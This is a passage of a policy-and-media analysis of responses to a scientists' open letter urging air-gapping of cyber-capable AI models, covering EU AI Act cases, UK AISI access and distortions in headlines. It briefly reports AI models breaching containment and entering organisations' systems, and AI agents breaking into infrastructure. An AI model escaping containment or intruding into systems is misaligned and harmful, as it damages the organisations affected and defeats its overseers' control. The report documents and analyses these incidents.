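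Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews's reporting on the requests to the two companies. They concerned the attack on Hugging Face and the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered. The Commission's AI Office had first reviewed documents the companies provided voluntarily, but judged them insufficient. At a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said the office had "started enforcing these rules".

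Three days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers still disagreed about the Act's reach. The Commission may soon test it. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office was preparing formal cases against both companies (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The office could open them in December, though its decision might slip into January.

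News reports differ on the maximum fine. Faisal puts it at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while Dunya News mentions 7%. The 3% figure applies here because the Act reserves 7% for banned uses of AI. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion rather than €2.8 billion.

A fine of either size would go far beyond what the scientists requested. The cases would concern breaches from the summer, and the Commission was asking questions before the letter appeared, so it would probably have reached this point anyway.

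### Britain's access to American models

Reuters also mentioned in its story about the letter that the Trump administration had lifted its block on American laboratories giving AISI early access to their models. That decision also came before the letter.

The dispute began in September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported on 25 September that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 in response. Butcher calls the White House's instruction an order, while Reuters calls it a request.

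The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, though the decision may have been made slightly earlier. The newspaper credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

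Containment at AISI is more important now that its access has been restored, because the institute can again receive models before the public does and often tests them without their usual safeguards. The episode also shows that any international body that depends on national institutes for evidence is vulnerable, since one government was able to interrupt another's access within weeks.

### Reporting rules announced just before the letter

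On 9 October, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Four days later, the scientists also used the word "must" in their demand. The Straits Times' story doesn't mention a deadline, a penalty or who would receive the reports, so the two demands are hard to compare in detail.

The announcement was a noticeable change of tone. In late September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) had contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position. Reuters described the decision on British access as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work, which would mean the change began before the scientists published anything.

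Britain was also preparing reporting rules. Narayan planned to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 October, a day before the letter. According to Butcher, the amendments would tighten the rules for how critical infrastructure operators report AI-related security breaches.

Under the British rules, a water company, for example, would have to report a break-in by an AI agent, whereas the scientists want the report to come from the organisation whose containment failed. Each approach would miss some cases, because sometimes only the developer notices a breach and sometimes the victim notices first.

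Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. An air gap would make remote theft much harder, although the scientists don't make this argument.

### Later measures that resemble the letter's requests

Governments announced several measures in November and December that overlap with the letter, but earlier events explain each of them. Australia's planned incident-reporting law followed the Medicare breach. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already promised at the UN to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards when he proposed his "Manchester Compact". The White House's December deadlines implement the September accord.

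No public evidence shows that any government changed its plans because of the letter. The people who drafted these measures may have read it, and hundreds of signatures from established scientists could have made a decision easier to defend.

### How widely the press covered it

At least five news agencies covered the letter: Reuters, The Canadian Press, the Spanish agencies EFE and Europa Press, and the German financial service dpa-AFX. Outlets in several regions published their stories, including bdnews24 in Bangladesh, which ran the Reuters story, and CNN Chile, which ran EFE's.

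Coverage was probably heaviest in Canada. The Canadian Press story appeared on paNOW in Prince Albert, CKOM in Saskatoon, the website of the Winnipeg Free Press and the national business channel BNN Bloomberg. It began with the "dozens of Canadian academics" among the signatories, and it could also mention a failed attack on a Canadian government website that had become public two weeks earlier. Europa Press similarly highlighted the signatories who worked in Spain.

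The coverage seems to have lasted only a few days. Most stories appeared on 13 or 14 October, and the latest known story is Kervin's, from 16 October.

These stories contain little argument about the proposals. BetaKit's interview with the signatory David Lie is the main comment from a supporter. Reuters mentioned Yann LeCun's view of the incidents but didn't quote him on the letter. The subtitle of Landymore's article on the technology site Futurism, "A breath of reasonable air", is approving but doesn't address the difficulties. None of the stories discusses how an air gap would affect models that customers use online, although this is probably the strongest objection to a literal reading of the letter.

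### Headlines compared with the text

Several headlines and summaries made the proposals sound broader or stricter than they are. The wording in the third column comes from *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*.

| Source | Its wording | The scientists' wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landymore, headline | Models are "So Out of Control" that they need air-gapping | A "currently limited ability to predict" what models will do | Loses the limit to cyber-capable models and the operators' share of the blame |
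| Landymore, article | AI systems offline "until they're proven safe" | "initially default to airgapping cyber-capable models" | Loses "default" and adds a test of safety |
| BetaKit, headline | "international AI regulator" | A body that "standardizes" best practices and records failures | Adds regulatory power |
| Reuters, headline on bdnews24 | A body "to enforce safety standards" | The same | Adds enforcement |
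| Reuters, article | "advanced AI models should initially be isolated" | "initially default to airgapping cyber-capable models" | Keeps "initially" but loses "default" and widens the group of models |
| Kervin, summary | Hacking-capable models offline "by default" | The same | Keeps the default but loses "initially" |

Landymore's "until they're proven safe" is the most serious of these changes. It conflicts with the scientists' balance rule, which would be unnecessary if every model had to be proven safe before going online. The scientists also want the international body to develop ways of giving models more access, so they expect to manage some remaining risk.

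The mistake may have come from relying on other outlets' reports. Landymore's article credits Reuters for its account of the letter and takes a quotation from BNN Bloomberg's copy of the Canadian Press story. That quotation includes the words "in the short term", so Futurism's readers could see the milder wording directly below the stricter version.

"Out of control" also leaves out the lapse in security practice, which was half of the scientists' diagnosis, so the headline makes the people who ran the tests seem less responsible. BNN Bloomberg placed the story below a video whose caption mentioned warnings that AI would "kill us all or take over the internet within months". The scientists predicted neither, though they did predict more damaging attacks on infrastructure.

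The word "enforce" probably did not come from Reuters' reporter. The article itself says the body would "oversee" containment standards, which is vaguer than "enforce" but still stronger than the letter's wording. BetaKit's headline is similarly misleading, though the paragraphs that follow describe the body's tasks correctly. These words could matter politically because the Trump administration has rejected international control of AI.

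The Canadian Press was more careful. Its headline kept the word "unless", and its story quoted the scientists' short-term advice in full. The story conveyed their call for shared standards, but left out their proposals to keep a record of containment failures and require companies to report them.
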